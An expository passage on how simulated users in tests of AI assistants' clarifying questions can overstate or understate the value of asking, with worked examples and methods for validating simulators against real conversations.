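If a simulated user makes the task too easy for two assistants by the same amount, comparing them can still show which one is better. Tests of asking often don't meet this condition, because a simulated user who always knows the answer helps only the assistant that asks.

Many such tests guarantee that the simulated user has an answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their simulated user the intended meaning of each question and the instruction "You know what you meant". In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the model playing the user received the correct reply in advance and returned it whenever the assistant's question matched the expected one. *ClarEval* (2026) used prepared replies. If a coding agent asked how to order a list, the reply was to sort it in descending order.

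Real users, like the shop owner whose checkout kept timing out, may not have such an answer. For example, *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that a typical user couldn't answer a question about the internal state of a program's cache.

The Lisbon example shows how much this can matter. The assistant was 70% sure of the user's preference, and a fully reliable answer was worth 3 points. Suppose being asked takes up time that the user values at 2 points. A simulated user always answers, so asking gains 3 − 2 = 1 point. But if only 60% of real users can give a useful answer, and the rest say something like "whatever's reasonable", asking loses 0.2 points on average (0.6 × 3 − 2). A test that uses simulated users and doesn't count their time would show a gain of 3 points, even though the question leaves real users slightly worse off on average.

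Simulated users can also make questions look less useful than they are. Those in *Clarification Is Not Enough* replied "irrelevant" to any question that didn't match the expected one, even if a person would have found it helpful. Others have instructions to answer only what the assistant asks, whereas a person asked about price or time might volunteer, "I have a meeting there at two." And a simulated user that gives every detail in its first message leaves little to ask about. But in tests where researchers have hidden information that the simulated user can always supply, asking probably looks more useful than it is.

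### What carries over to people

An unrealistic simulated user can still teach an assistant something useful, as the picture assistant's results with real people showed. But those results also showed that the simulation was wrong about when people stop answering. The impatient simulated user stopped after a random number of questions, regardless of how useful the questions were, whereas real people answered fewer questions from the better assistant. The researchers suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and continue if something important is missing. If so, a realistic simulated user's patience should depend on what it has already been able to explain.

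*MIMESIS* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It trained a simulated user on human conversations and taught it 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight test environments, agents trained with this simulated user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, even when tested with nine simulated users that were new to them. This shows that the agents hadn't merely adapted to one simulated user. But all nine were models, and they may share habits that people don't have.

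A simulation can also be good enough for one purpose but not another. The model in *AutoSim* was poor at imitating someone typing a search, but its judgments of which results were relevant already agreed with those of human assessors.

### Making a simulation usable

Developers can compare a simulated user with records of real conversations, but the usual measures miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, removing requirements or making the user stop early. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults. None detected when a simulated user favoured one agent, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to approve broken work than for normal ones.

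Their own method checks whether simulated users rank agents in the right order, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. It detected all ten faults, but the same team chose the faults and designed the method, so it may do less well on others. When they tested six simulated users against 351 real sessions, none was best on all three checks, and the one that ranked agents most accurately did not behave most like people.

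Simulated users in tests of asking also need to vary in what they know and how patient they are. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) includes users who give vague answers, go off topic, contradict themselves or refuse to answer. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* bases its personas on real conversations and includes one who changes their mind. Developers can use real conversations to estimate how common each kind of user is. If they make up the proportions, an assistant could learn to stop asking questions that most people would happily answer.

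Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents on a broad set of tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set that includes easy and hard ones. Developers should report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulated users. They should also test the simulation on human conversations that they didn't use to improve it.

Participants in that final test should have something at stake. A developer could offer the Lisbon assistant to travellers booking their own trips and randomly decide whether it asks about price and time before proposing a flight. The developer would record how many people ignore the question, how many abandon the booking, and how many later change or cancel the ticket. The test should include travellers who speak different dialects or are new to such assistants, since overall averages can hide how badly the assistant works for them.
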